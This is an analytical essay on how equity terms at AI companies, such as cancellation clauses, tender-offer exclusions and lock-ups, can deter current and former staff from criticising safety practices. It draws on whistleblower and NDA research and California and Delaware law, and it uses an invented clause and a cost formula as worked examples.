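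Some companies exclude former employees from share sales because of where they now work. Axios reported in *Rippling bans share sales by ex-employees who now work for rivals* (2024) that Rippling, which sells staff-management software, had kept former employees at eight rivals out of a $590 million tender offer. A private company has no duty to hold a tender offer, or to include former staff if it does, so former employees will find it hard to challenge their exclusion as a broken promise unless their equity papers give them a right to take part.

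A holder who is excluded from a tender offer might find a private buyer, but if the papers void any transfer the company has not approved, that buyer would not get the shares. The tender offer and transfer clauses therefore have to be read together. Exclusion is an inconvenience if the company may not "unreasonably withhold" its consent to a transfer, but if it may refuse for any reason, the holder can be left unable to sell any shares until they trade publicly.

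Charitable gifts can depend on the same discretion. OpenAI had held rounds in which current staff could donate vested equity and receive tax benefits. According to messages seen by CNBC, future rounds would probably be for "active employees only". Someone who had planned to give away most of her equity would have lost that option by leaving.

### Unvested equity

The ordinary loss of unvested units affects what people say mainly while they are still employed, because a company that can dismiss someone at will can also stop her vesting. Shorter waiting periods, like those at OpenAI and xAI, weaken that pressure a little. But they also mean that new employees hold vested equity earlier, so they have reason to check much sooner the cancellation and repurchase clauses that can take it away.

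Companies can also speed up vesting. Before its listing, SpaceX told staff that it was moving a vesting date from May to April, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026). Everyone with shares due on that date benefited. If the papers let the board accelerate vesting for individuals, a company can offer a departing employee some of her unvested units in return for signing an exit agreement. That offer resembles severance, because she would otherwise have lost those units. The figures in the exit agreement should show whether the company is offering unvested units or only letting her keep units she had already earned.

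### What Anthropic and SpaceX have filed

Private companies rarely publish these papers, and Vox called the details of OpenAI's tender offers a tightly kept secret. But a company that lists its shares in the United States has to file its main equity plans with the Securities and Exchange Commission, where anyone can read them.

Anthropic did so in October 2026. Its equity plans are among the 14 material contracts attached to its registration statement and described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The contracts also cover severance, but Rijo's list includes no standard exit agreement for ordinary staff. Companies may redact parts of their exhibits that they treat as confidential and not material, and Anthropic redacted large parts of its commercial agreements, such as prices for computing hardware.

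Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a special Class E stock, which the company issues to employees other than its co-founders. According to Rijo, holders forfeit this stock if they go to work for a competitor. Criticizing the company does not trigger the forfeiture. The stock carries no economic rights and votes only on certain limited matters, so a researcher who moved to a rival would lose a small say in the company but no money.

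SpaceX's filings matter to AI staff because the company has merged with xAI. Its June 2026 registration covers seven equity plans, including two from xAI and one from X Holdings, the parent of Musk's social network. Under xAI's 2025 plan alone, people held restricted stock units for 24.6 million SpaceX shares. Those units were worth about $3.3 billion at $135 a share, the price SpaceX used to calculate the filing fee on shares reserved for new grants.

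Former xAI staff are not necessarily subject to the repurchase and tender rules that TechCrunch described. Their units now pay out in SpaceX shares, but SpaceX registered them under the xAI plans, so the conditions for losing them should be in those plans and in each person's grant agreement. New grants come under SpaceX's *Amended and Restated 2024 Equity Incentive Plan* (2026), which the board first adopted nine months after TechCrunch's report and restated in June 2026. The reported terms are therefore good evidence of what SpaceX once asked of its staff, but weaker evidence of what a grant made today contains.

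A filed plan may also let the company add conditions in individual grant agreements, and companies usually file only a standard form of these. SpaceX gives participants a separate prospectus about their plan, which it does not file and is not required to. The employee may therefore hold papers that journalists and researchers cannot find, and only she can compare them with the public version.

### What changes when the shares trade publicly

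After a company lists, shareholders can sell on the stock exchange without its invitation, so excluding them from tender offers or refusing consent loses most of its effect. A former SpaceX employee whom the company had barred in 2024 had no date by which she could expect to sell. SpaceX listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and if she still held her shares, they then had a public market.

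Existing shareholders normally agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing during which they may not sell, and Anthropic lifted this restriction in stages. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their holdings when trading began on 19 November 2026. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) put the first-day total at up to 315 million shares, whose holders included former employees and consultants as well as current staff. Four more releases, for investors as well as staff, were due between 15 December and 2 February, and others were to follow over about a year.

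A fixed timetable like this gives the company little leverage over any one person, because the dates do not depend on what she says. The risk comes from the exceptions, so a holder should check who can release shares early and whether that person can release them for some holders but not others.

A company's powers to cancel or claw back equity can outlast the lock-up. Many listed companies make their awards subject to any clawback policy in force, including one they adopt after the grant. Some plans also let the administrator add terms for taking back shares the holder has already received. Repurchase rights sometimes end when the company lists, but only if the papers provide for it.

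How exposed a former employee remains depends on what equity she holds. *Form 4* (Rao, 2026) reports that Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, exercised options on 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each on 27 November 2026 and sold the shares the same day at around $90 to $92, bringing in roughly $75 million before tax. He kept options on another 11.1 million shares. An unexercised option is a promise that the company can refuse to honour if the plan gives grounds. To recover money from a completed sale, the company would have to demand repayment and, if the seller refused, bring a claim. A former researcher with far less equity is likewise most exposed while she holds options or stock units that the company has yet to turn into shares.

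### Reading an invented clause

Suppose the engineer finds this clause in the operating agreement of her former employer, which is still private:

> 11.4 A Holder's Vested Units shall remain outstanding after Termination, subject to the Holder's continued compliance with the Separation Terms. If the Manager determines in good faith that a Holder has engaged in Detrimental Conduct, the Company may, within twelve months of learning of the conduct, repurchase any or all of the Holder's Vested Units for the lower of Fair Market Value and Grant Value. Units that the Company does not repurchase shall not be Eligible Units for the purposes of Article 9.

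A search for "forfeit", "cancel" or "clawback" finds nothing here. She has to look up the capitalised terms in the definitions. "Separation Terms" are whatever terms the company requires when someone leaves. "Detrimental Conduct" includes any statement reasonably likely to harm the company's reputation. Article 9 governs tender offers. "Grant Value" is the value of a unit on the day of the grant, which in her case was $250. She has 3,000 vested units, now worth $500 each.

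The words "subject to" make the first sentence conditional on an exit agreement that the company has not yet written, even though the sentence reads like a guarantee that she will keep her units. It may therefore both require her to sign that agreement and let the company cancel her units if she breaches it. She would need to check whether any other clause sets out what happens if she does not comply.

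Suppose she posts her remark that the company's published safety policy is too weak to rely on. The manager, another entity in the same group, decides whether this was Detrimental Conduct. It must act in good faith but does not have to hear her side, and the definition has no exception for true statements. The time limit doesn't help her much either, because the twelve months run from the day the company learns of the statement, so a post she writes ten years after leaving would start a new period.

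The company can then buy her units at Grant Value or the market price, whichever is lower. It pays $250 a unit, or $750,000 for a holding worth $1.5 million. If the market price had fallen to $100, it would pay $100 a unit. If the papers had set Grant Value at $0, the figure that OpenAI's staff had to put on their tax forms, it would pay nothing, which would have the same effect as cancelling her units.

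The last sentence may be the most useful to the company, which can apply it without spending any money. Any units the company chooses not to buy are no longer "Eligible Units", so she cannot sell them in a tender offer. The sentence is also ambiguous. Because it follows the one about Detrimental Conduct, it most naturally applies only after the manager has made a finding, but it does not repeat that condition. The company could argue that the sentence covers every former employee whose units it has not bought back, including those who never said anything. Before accepting a grant on these terms, she could ask the company to confirm in writing which reading it intends and to attach the Separation Terms.

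## Estimating what speaking out costs and how far the threat deters

The engineer who finds clause 11.4 in her papers knows what the company could do if she criticised it. To decide whether to speak, she also needs a rough idea of what it would cost her. A short formula gives one:

expected cost = qE + (1 − q)dE + L

E is the value of the former employee's vested equity, and q is her estimate of the chance that the company will cancel it if she speaks. If the company doesn't cancel it, she keeps her units but cannot sell them, and d is the share of their value she loses as a result. L is what she expects to spend on lawyers.

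### A worked example

Suppose a former researcher holds vested equity worth $2 million. She puts the chance of cancellation at 10%. If the equity isn't cancelled, she expects to be barred from selling it, which she thinks would cost her 40% of its value. She also expects to spend $100,000 on lawyers. These figures are invented. The expected loss is 0.1 × $2 million, or $200,000, from cancellation and 0.9 × 0.4 × $2 million, or $720,000, from the bar on selling. With the lawyers' fees, the expected cost of speaking is $1.02 million.

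About 70% of that comes from the bar on selling. Cancellation would cost her $2 million, compared with $800,000 for the bar, but she thinks it is unlikely. The formula also makes the strong assumption that the company will bar her from selling whenever it does not cancel her equity. If she thought the company would bar her only half the time, the total would fall to $660,000, and the bar would still account for more than half of it.

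The value of d depends mainly on how long she would have to wait to sell. If she expects she can sell in four years, and would want a return of about 13.6% a year for the delay and the risk, each dollar of equity is worth 60 cents to her today, so d is 0.4. If the company will list its shares in six months, the same rate gives a d of about 0.06 and a total cost of about $410,000.

The table reworks the example with the threats removed.

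| Threats in place | Cancellation | Bar on selling | Lawyers | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $200,000 | $720,000 | $100,000 | $1,020,000 |
| Bar on selling only | $0 | $800,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Cancellation only | $200,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A promise never to cancel vested equity lowers her cost by only $120,000, or about 12%, if the company can still shut her out of every sale. OpenAI made roughly this change when it stopped threatening one former employee with cancellation and warned him instead that he could not take part in tender offers. Removing both threats lowers the cost by 90%. She would still want a lawyer to check what she planned to publish, because her duty of confidentiality to the company and defamation law would still apply.

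These results depend on her thinking that cancellation is unlikely. When d is 0.4, cancellation accounts for more than half of the cost once q exceeds about 29%, and someone who believes a written threat will set q well above that.

An expected cost also understates the danger for anyone whose equity is most of what she owns. A 10% chance of losing $2 million is tolerable for someone with $20 million, but much less so for someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position. The formula also covers only money tied to the equity and legal fees, so it leaves out lost friendships, lost job offers, and the good she hopes to do by speaking.

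### Belief and legal truth

The q in the formula is the researcher's own estimate, and it may be far from the true frequency. If OpenAI never cancelled anyone's vested equity, as it stated, the true frequency was zero. Yet Kokotajlo assumed he would lose all of his. If the researcher assumes the same, q is 1 and her cost rises to $2.1 million. She would weigh that figure in deciding whether to speak out, whatever the company privately intended.

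A lawyer's opinion that the clause is void would lower q, but probably not to zero. The company might disagree, and she would have to sue to find out who was right. She would be paying lawyers and unable to sell her equity during the case, so even a clause that a court would eventually strike down can be expensive to defy.

The best evidence that people obey unenforceable terms comes from noncompetes, clauses in which employees promise not to join a competitor, which California and some other US states do not enforce. *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018) uses a 2014 survey of 11,505 people in the US labour force, roughly one in five of whom was bound by such a clause. Employees named the clause as a factor in turning down about 40% of the offers they received from competitors. Whether they saw it as a barrier was unrelated to how strictly their state enforced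 noncompetes, but strongly related to their beliefs about enforcement. Those who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it.

Much of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the employer had reminded people of the clause. A reminder was associated with a 39-point increase in the likelihood of refusing an offer. OpenAI's emails to departing staff about their equity were reminders of this sort, and they arrived in the week when staff had to decide.

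*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) reports that people with noncompetes changed jobs less often, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. Ignorance of the law explains part of this. About 70% of employees in states that do not enforce noncompetes wrongly believed that theirs was enforceable, according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. In an experiment described in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) told employees whether their noncompete was enforceable. This changed what employees believed and what they said they would do, but an unenforceable clause remained a factor in whether they would take a new job.

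The survey results are correlations, and people who sign noncompetes may differ from people who do not in ways that also affect how often they change jobs. Of those who had ever signed one, 67% said it had never influenced a decision about changing jobs. Among signers with more than a bachelor's degree, whose education is closer to that of AI laboratory staff, 41% said it had influenced at least one such decision.

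Applying these results to speech requires some guesswork, but there is reason to expect a stronger effect. Someone who obeys an unenforceable noncompete may give up a better-paid job, so she has a financial reason to test the clause. A former researcher usually loses no money by keeping quiet, so less fear should be enough to stop her from speaking.

Events whose cause is disputed can also raise q. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that such a dismissal sends a message to everyone still at the company because almost nobody can prove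 it was retaliation. Colleagues who cannot tell which account is true may become more cautious even if the company is telling the truth.

### Why the first person pays most

Suppose ten former researchers hold the same equity on the same terms, and all want to make the same criticism. The first to speak faces the full $1.02 million. If the company does nothing in response, the next might put the chance of cancellation at 2% and the chance of exclusion from sales at 20%, and spend only $20,000 on lawyers because she can reuse some of the advice. Her expected cost would be about $217,000. If the company punishes the first researcher, most of the others will stay quiet.

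In either case, the first speaker bears the cost of finding out, so each of the ten would prefer someone else to start. All ten might be willing to speak at a cost of $217,000, yet none does. OpenAI's confidentiality clause made this worse by hiding what had happened to people who refused to sign, and Kokotajlo went ahead without knowing. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage with making the company back down, and that lowered the cost of speaking for everyone after Kokotajlo.

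Employees can partly protect themselves from retaliation by speaking out together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A company can hardly exclude hundreds of its staff from a tender offer for signing a letter. But a group letter can only include what all its signers already know or believe. If only five people saw the result of a safety test, the company can easily identify each of them.

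### What people reveal when contracts stop forbidding it

In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) uses these laws and employer reviews on Glassdoor to measure what the agreements had suppressed. The paper counts non-disparagement clauses as NDAs. Its main estimate is based on about 3.65 million reviews from 2015 to 2021.

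The three states passed other workplace laws at around the same time, so simply comparing reviews before and after could have been misleading. The researchers therefore combined comparisons of reviews before and after each law, between states with and without one, and between industries where NDAs are more and less common. The share of workers bound by an NDA ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If the NDA rules mattered, ratings should have fallen most in the NDA-heavy industries of the three states, and only after the laws took effect.

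In an industry with average NDA use, the typical rating fell by about 0.16 stars on a five-star scale, or nearly 5%, and one-star reviews became 16% more likely. Reviewers wrote 8% more about a workplace's drawbacks but no more about its advantages. The share of reviews that mentioned harassment or bullying rose by 22%, from roughly 1.9% to 2.3%. Reviewers also became 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of being traced.

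The final version of the study appeared in 2026 with similar figures. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The fall in ratings was concentrated among employers that already had low ones, so the agreements had apparently been protecting the worst employers most.

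Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs around the time the laws passed. This fits the evidence on noncompetes, because a legal right affects behaviour only if people know they have it.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, studied the same three laws through the business press, comparing companies headquartered in the three states with companies elsewhere from 2018 to 2021. After the laws, negative articles about the covered companies increased relative to the others, as did articles citing employees or anonymous sources. Financial news did not change. This pattern supports their explanation, since the laws freed people to talk about misconduct but not to disclose trade secrets.

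The increase came mainly from companies with large workforces and from those the press already followed closely. Holstead and colleagues suggest that a company with many employees finds it harder to identify who spoke to a journalist. AI developers attract attention, but they employ few people relative to their value. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025, and few of them would have known about any one decision on security or testing. Anonymity may therefore protect their staff less than it protects staff at a large retailer or bank.

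Both studies are good evidence that contracts suppress true but unwelcome information, and that some of it comes out when the law restricts those contracts. They are weaker evidence about how much AI staff would reveal. The laws covered unlawful conduct, while many concerns about AI involve legal conduct. The laws also did not address equity, so neither study measures what people say when a company gives up the power to cancel or freeze their holdings. Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, and a researcher who criticises a safety policy under her own name has more to fear than an anonymous reviewer who complains about her manager.

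### People who speak in spite of the cost

Much of the research on whistleblowers concerns financial fraud, including a 2010 study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of who exposes corporate fraud. Holstead and colleagues describe this literature as mostly about reports to regulators, in a field where regulators offer large rewards. An AI researcher who thinks a safety test was inadequate will often have no fraud to report and no reward to hope for. Fraud research can show that employees hold information outsiders lack, but it is a poor guide to how many AI staff would come forward.

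*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020 and drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 43–57% suffered career damage. These figures are ranges because the sources were inconclusive in some cases. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, and 27% had financial motives among their reasons.

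Factors other than money also held these people back. Fear of retaliation weighed against reporting in at least 43% of cases, the prospect of losing social standing in at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%. This doubt lowers the benefit of speaking, whereas the formula covers only what a person would lose by it. A researcher who expects to be ignored may stay silent even if she would lose almost nothing by speaking.

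All 30 people spoke out, so the sample cannot show how many others a threat silenced. Lists of notable cases also overrepresent dramatic ones, in which retaliation may be more common or just better recorded. Selection also partly explains the high share of moral motives, because people who care mostly about money, on whom a threat to equity should work best, would have dropped out before appearing on any list.

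### What AI staff report

There is little systematic evidence from AI companies themselves. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has set up an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, which asks about concerns that people could raise, barriers to raising them, how companies evaluate them and which channels exist. In June 2026 AIWI was still inviting responses and planned to publish a report.

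The survey results will depend on which staff choose to take part. People with a grievance may be over-represented, while the most frightened may stay away because they don't trust any promise of anonymity. AIWI tries to screen out impostors by asking about details that only people in the industry would know, but it does not require anyone to name an employer. To test the cost model, a survey would have to ask separately about vested equity, future pay and reputation, since "fear of retaliation" could refer to any of them.

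In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI founder Karl Koch said that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about whistleblowing policies. He declined to name the company.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study which found that AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared damage to their reputation. "AI workers" is a broad group, and many of them may have little to do with the companies that build the most advanced AI. But their reason matters for the model, because people can worry about looking foolish or disloyal without any contract, and removing every threat to equity would leave that worry in place.

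### Jacob Coxon and the cost of leaving

On 7 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a long post on X. He had spent three years working on how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. By 9 September the post had more than 115 million views. In an interview that day he said he had been at Anthropic for only four months, two months short of when his first equity would have vested (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

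Coxon lost unvested equity because he left when he did. He would have lost it even if he had said nothing, and he could have kept the first instalment by staying two more months and then publishing the same post. The loss did not depend on a threat from Anthropic. Kokotajlo had already earned the equity he expected to lose, and he put it at risk by refusing to sign. News reports that say both men gave up their equity to speak make the two losses sound alike.

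The value of Coxon's grant is not public. If the engineer's 4,800 units had come with a six-month wait, 600 of them, worth $150,000 at $250 each, would have vested when it ended. By leaving after four months, she would have lost those units and the chance to earn the rest.

Coxon's departure still makes his warning more credible, because he did not wait for the money. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was concerned that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. His sacrifice shows that he was sincere, but it adds no evidence about what Anthropic had done.

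Coxon's OpenAI equity is a more relevant test of the threat because he still held it, and could not freely sell it, when he publicly accused the company of acting irresponsibly. He may have believed OpenAI's assurances that it would not retaliate, or he may have expected retaliation and spoken anyway. One case cannot show which is more common, but it shows that equity in a private AI company does not silence everyone.

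For an employee who is still at the company, the formula needs another term, fU, where U is the value of her unvested equity and f is the chance she believes there is that the company will dismiss her for speaking. At least 77% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were still employed when they first reported, and 20–30% of all those in the sample were unjustly dismissed. An employee with $2 million in unvested equity who put the chance at 25% would add $500,000 to her expected cost.

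Someone dismissed unlawfully may not get her unvested equity back. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes US case law on unvested equity as unsettled.

### Would shareholders stay quiet anyway?

Employees who own part of a company lose money if its value falls, so they have a reason to keep bad news to themselves even if the company has no power over their equity. If this explains most of the silence, removing cancellation clauses and opening tender offers to critics would change little.

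The main evidence for this objection comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined companies accused of misreporting their finances. It compared the stock options they gave ordinary employees with those at similar companies and with their own grants in other years. Fortune (2017) reports that the sample covered 663 firms that faced litigation from 1996 to 2011. Posner (2016) gives it as 784 class-action cases, presumably because some firms faced more than one.

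Companies accused of misreporting granted 14% more options during the alleged misreporting than companies that were not accused, and their grants fell by 32% after the misreporting stopped. Among the accused companies, those with no employee whistleblower granted options worth an average of 2.44% of the company's stock, 78% more than the 1.37% average at those with one.

Options give employees a particularly strong reason to protect the share price. An employee whose option lets her buy a $250 share for $200 could make $50 by exercising it today. If the share price falls by 10%, to $225, her gain halves. False accounts usually inflate the share price, so exposing them would destroy much of the options' value even if the company cancelled none of them.

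The study cannot establish that the options caused the silence. Sloan (2016), discussing the paper, called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. Companies that grant many options may differ from others in their growth, their culture or how closely staff watch the accounts. The researchers also could not observe how many employees knew about the misreporting and decided to say nothing.

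One argument is that ownership should make people speak sooner. A long-term shareholder gains if someone stops a fraud early, and an employee who cannot sell her shares for years is a long-term shareholder. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out this reasoning but also cites studies in which options and unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing.

Ownership and the company's threats differ most in how much the researcher stands to lose. In the worked example, the two threats add $920,000 to the cost of speaking. Her criticism would have to cut the company's value by 46% for ordinary ownership to cost her as much. A fall of 5%, which would be remarkable for one former employee's post, would cost her $100,000. Revealing a large accounting fraud might well halve a share price, but criticism of a safety policy rarely will. Coxon's post did not prevent Anthropic from listing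 in November at a price that left its staff with an average of nearly $44 million each, although nobody can know what the price would have been without it.

Employee ownership probably deters critics more through their colleagues' losses than through their own. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value after the listing would have cost the average employee nearly $440,000. A critic might accept a small loss herself but hesitate to impose one like that on her friends, who might not forgive her. In Beri and Baker's cases, fear of losing social standing deterred people at least as often as fear of retaliation.

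Even this pressure does not silence everyone. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public within weeks, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Two current employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of what he had written. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Their statements were probably safer than an accusation about a particular product, because neither revealed a specific failure and Anthropic had long presented itself as the laboratory most worried about such risks.

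All shareholders also bear the ordinary loss in proportion to what they own, and a critic can avoid it by selling before she speaks. A company that can cancel units or refuse a sale can impose a loss on the critic alone and prevent her from selling first. Without those powers, she would risk only the ordinary loss, like any other shareholder, and in the worked example that is much the smaller of the two losses.

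## Judging whether a forfeiture would hold in court

A company can write almost any condition into its equity papers, but a judge or arbitrator may refuse to enforce it. The result depends heavily on which state's law applies, so a lawyer would settle that before examining the promise itself. California law protects pay that staff have already earned, while Delaware law usually holds people to the contracts they signed.

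### Which state's law governs

Many leading AI companies are incorporated in Delaware but have most of their staff in or near San Francisco. Their equity papers tend to choose Delaware law, and sometimes Delaware courts. Section 925 of California's Labor Code, set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, limits that choice. An employer may not, as a condition of employment, require someone who mainly lives and works in California to take a dispute that arose there elsewhere or to give up the protection of California law. The employee has to ask a court to set aside a clause that does this, and the court may order the employer to pay her legal fees.

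Companies have argued that equity agreements fall outside this rule because nobody is dismissed for turning down units, and because the units come from a holding company, not the employer. Vice Chancellor Laster (2020) rejected both arguments in *Focus Financial Partners, LLC v. Holsopple*, although he sits on a Delaware court. Scott Holsopple worked in San Francisco for a wealth-management business and received units in its Delaware parent. When he left for a competitor, the parent sued him in Delaware. His offer letter had made between a third and a half of his expected annual pay depend on signing a unit agreement, and Laster held that this was enough to make signing a condition of employment. He rejected the holding-company argument because any employer could otherwise escape the statute by creating an affiliate to issue the equity. He also refused to let the parent rely on the forum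 clause in its operating agreement. OpenAI's staff held their units through a similar structure.

However, the decision concerned promises not to compete, poach clients or reveal secrets, which Laster tied to Holsopple's job. He treated the terms on vesting, forfeiture and repurchase separately, and left open whether California or Delaware had the greater interest in them. Delaware law creates the units as a form of property, while California has an interest in how employers pay people who live there. A company that cancels units because of criticism relies on both a promise never to criticise it, which resembles the terms Laster tied to the job, and a clause that reduces units to zero, which is a term of the units themselves.

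Section 925 also does not protect a researcher based in New York or London. It excludes an employee whose own lawyer negotiated the clause that sets which law or court applies, so someone who hires a lawyer to bargain over her exit agreement could lose the protection. On Laster's reading, she would not lose it by merely showing the papers to a lawyer. HRD's *If your company offers stock options to employees* describes a 2022 case against the e-cigarette maker Juul, in which a Californian appeal court held that section 925 did not cover claims a former employee brought as a shareholder. An AI company would probably argue that a dispute over cancelled units is likewise between a company and one of its members.

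### What the company gave for the promise

California's Civil Code defines consideration as a benefit "to which the promisor is not lawfully entitled". The only benefit OpenAI's exit agreement offered an employee in return for her promises was keeping her vested units. If those units were already hers, she received no consideration, and her promise of silence does not bind her. Even if they were not, an employee with no vested units received no consideration.

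The company would answer that her grant agreement always made the units conditional on a release, so by signing she kept units she would otherwise have lost. This is a good answer for an ordinary release of legal claims, because both sides agreed to that exchange when the company granted the units.

A recent ruling helps companies argue that equity still counts as consideration for an employee's promises after the employee forfeits it. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *North American Fire Ultimate Holdings, LP v. Doorly* (2026), Alan Doorly had accepted 300,000 units in his employer's parent company and promised, among other things, not to compete. The company dismissed him for setting up a rival business, and he automatically forfeited all his units, vested and unvested. The company then sued to enforce his promises. The lower court threw out the claim because the forfeiture had left Doorly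 with nothing in exchange for them. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that courts measure consideration on the day the parties make the contract, when Doorly's units had value.

That rule can also help a former employee. If the exit agreement is a separate contract, a court has to judge it as of the day she signed, when the company gave her only the units she had already earned. The company can avoid this result by showing that she had agreed to the promise in her original grant. This is easy for a release of claims, but for a ban on criticism the company has to show that the words "general release" included such a ban.

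*Doorly* also means that a former employee can lose her equity and still be bound by the promises she made for it. A federal court in Delaware had reached the opposite result in October 2025, according to LexBlog, when it refused to enforce a noncompete against an executive who had forfeited all his units. After *Doorly*, a researcher who promised silence in her grant agreement cannot assume that she is free to speak once the company cancels her units.

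Companies can fix a lack of consideration cheaply. In *Delaware Affirms Adequacy of Equity Awards as Non-Compete Contract Consideration Despite Forfeiture*, McDonald and Bookout warn employers against naming equity as the only thing the employee receives, and suggest adding benefits such as access to confidential information and continued employment. Neither would benefit someone who is leaving, but severance pay would. Courts seldom ask whether the amount paid was fair, so even a few thousand dollars might have been enough to support the promises in OpenAI's exit agreement.

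### Whether "general release" gave fair notice

Someone who agrees to sign a general release would expect to give up the right to sue, but would have no reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism. California's Civil Code supports that reading because it requires courts to interpret a condition that causes a forfeiture strictly against the party it benefits.

OpenAI would rely on the words "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which warned staff that it would decide the wording of the release. But California and Delaware both read a duty of good faith into contracts, so a party with discretion under a contract may not use it to obtain something outside the bargain. A customer entitled to a receipt "in acceptable form" can insist that it show the date, but cannot refuse every receipt until the shop gives him a discount. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could choose the wording of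 a release but could not add a different kind of promise.

If that is right, a departing employee could have returned a plain release of her legal claims within the 60 days and argued that she had met the condition. If she had won that argument, she would have kept her units without promising not to criticize the company. The company would no doubt have rejected her version, and a court would have had to decide whether the company had the right to do so.

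An employee who signed the longer agreement is in a weaker position, because she could see the ban when she signed. She could still argue that she signed under economic duress, meaning that the company made a wrongful threat and left her no reasonable alternative. She could also argue that the agreement was unconscionable. In California this requires some unfairness both in how the contract was made and in its terms, though more of one can make up for less of the other. OpenAI's seven-day deadline, its refusals to extend it and the size of the sum at risk would support her claim that the contract was made unfairly. A permanent ban in exchange for no new money would support her claim that the terms were unfair. The company would respond with her signed statement that she had acted without duress and had been free to use a lawyer.

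### Whether vested equity is a wage

If vested equity counts as wages, Californian law gives an employee much stronger protection than ordinary contract law does.

| Labor Code section | Rule | Possible use against a threat to vested equity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Wages are all amounts for labour, however the parties calculate them | Equity granted as pay may qualify |
| 201 and 202 | Earned wages are due at once on dismissal, and within 72 hours if an employee resigns without notice | The company cannot hold them back for a signature |
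| 206.5 | An employer may not require a release of claims to wages that are due unless it has paid them | A release signed to obtain those wages is void |
| 219 | No private agreement can set these rules aside | Her consent in the grant agreement is no defence |
| 221 | An employer may not take back wages it has paid | Cancelling units already delivered may be unlawful |

Section 206.5 fits OpenAI's procedure closely, because the company made people sign away claims over pay to keep what they had earned. But California courts let employers settle a genuine dispute about whether wages are due, and OpenAI could have argued that its 60-day condition created one. The section voids releases of wage claims but does not mention promises of silence, so an employee would need to persuade the court that the ban on criticism should be void along with the release, because the company had used the same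 unlawful pressure to obtain both.

The leading case on equity as wages is the California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his 1995 pay as restricted stock, which his employer sold to staff at a 25% discount. If he resigned within two years of an award, he would lose the shares and the pay he had used to buy them. He received 44 shares in July 1995 and 38 in January 1996. He resigned that March, lost all the shares, and sued to recover the pay he had spent on them.

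The court agreed that restricted stock is a wage but ruled against Schachter because he had not stayed for the required two years. An employee earns incentive pay only by meeting its conditions, so the company owed him no earned wages when he left. Under this ruling, an AI company can cancel unvested equity when an employee resigns.

The same reasoning suggests that equity becomes an earned wage once it vests. Sanford Heisler (2021), a law firm that represents employees, cites the case for the view that staff can bring a wage claim when an employer fails to deliver promised stock. But the court did not have to decide what happens to vested shares. If incentive pay is earned only when every condition is met, a company can argue that signing a release was one more condition, like staying for two years.

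A sensible reply to this draws on how the court treated an earlier case about holiday pay. The court explained that holiday pay rewards work already done, whereas Schachter's stock was an inducement to stay. A vesting period gives an employee a reason to stay, but a duty to sign papers after she has left cannot induce her to do any more work. By then the company has received all the service it was paying for. The comparison is limited because a separate statute protects holiday pay from forfeiture, and no equivalent statute specifically protects equity.

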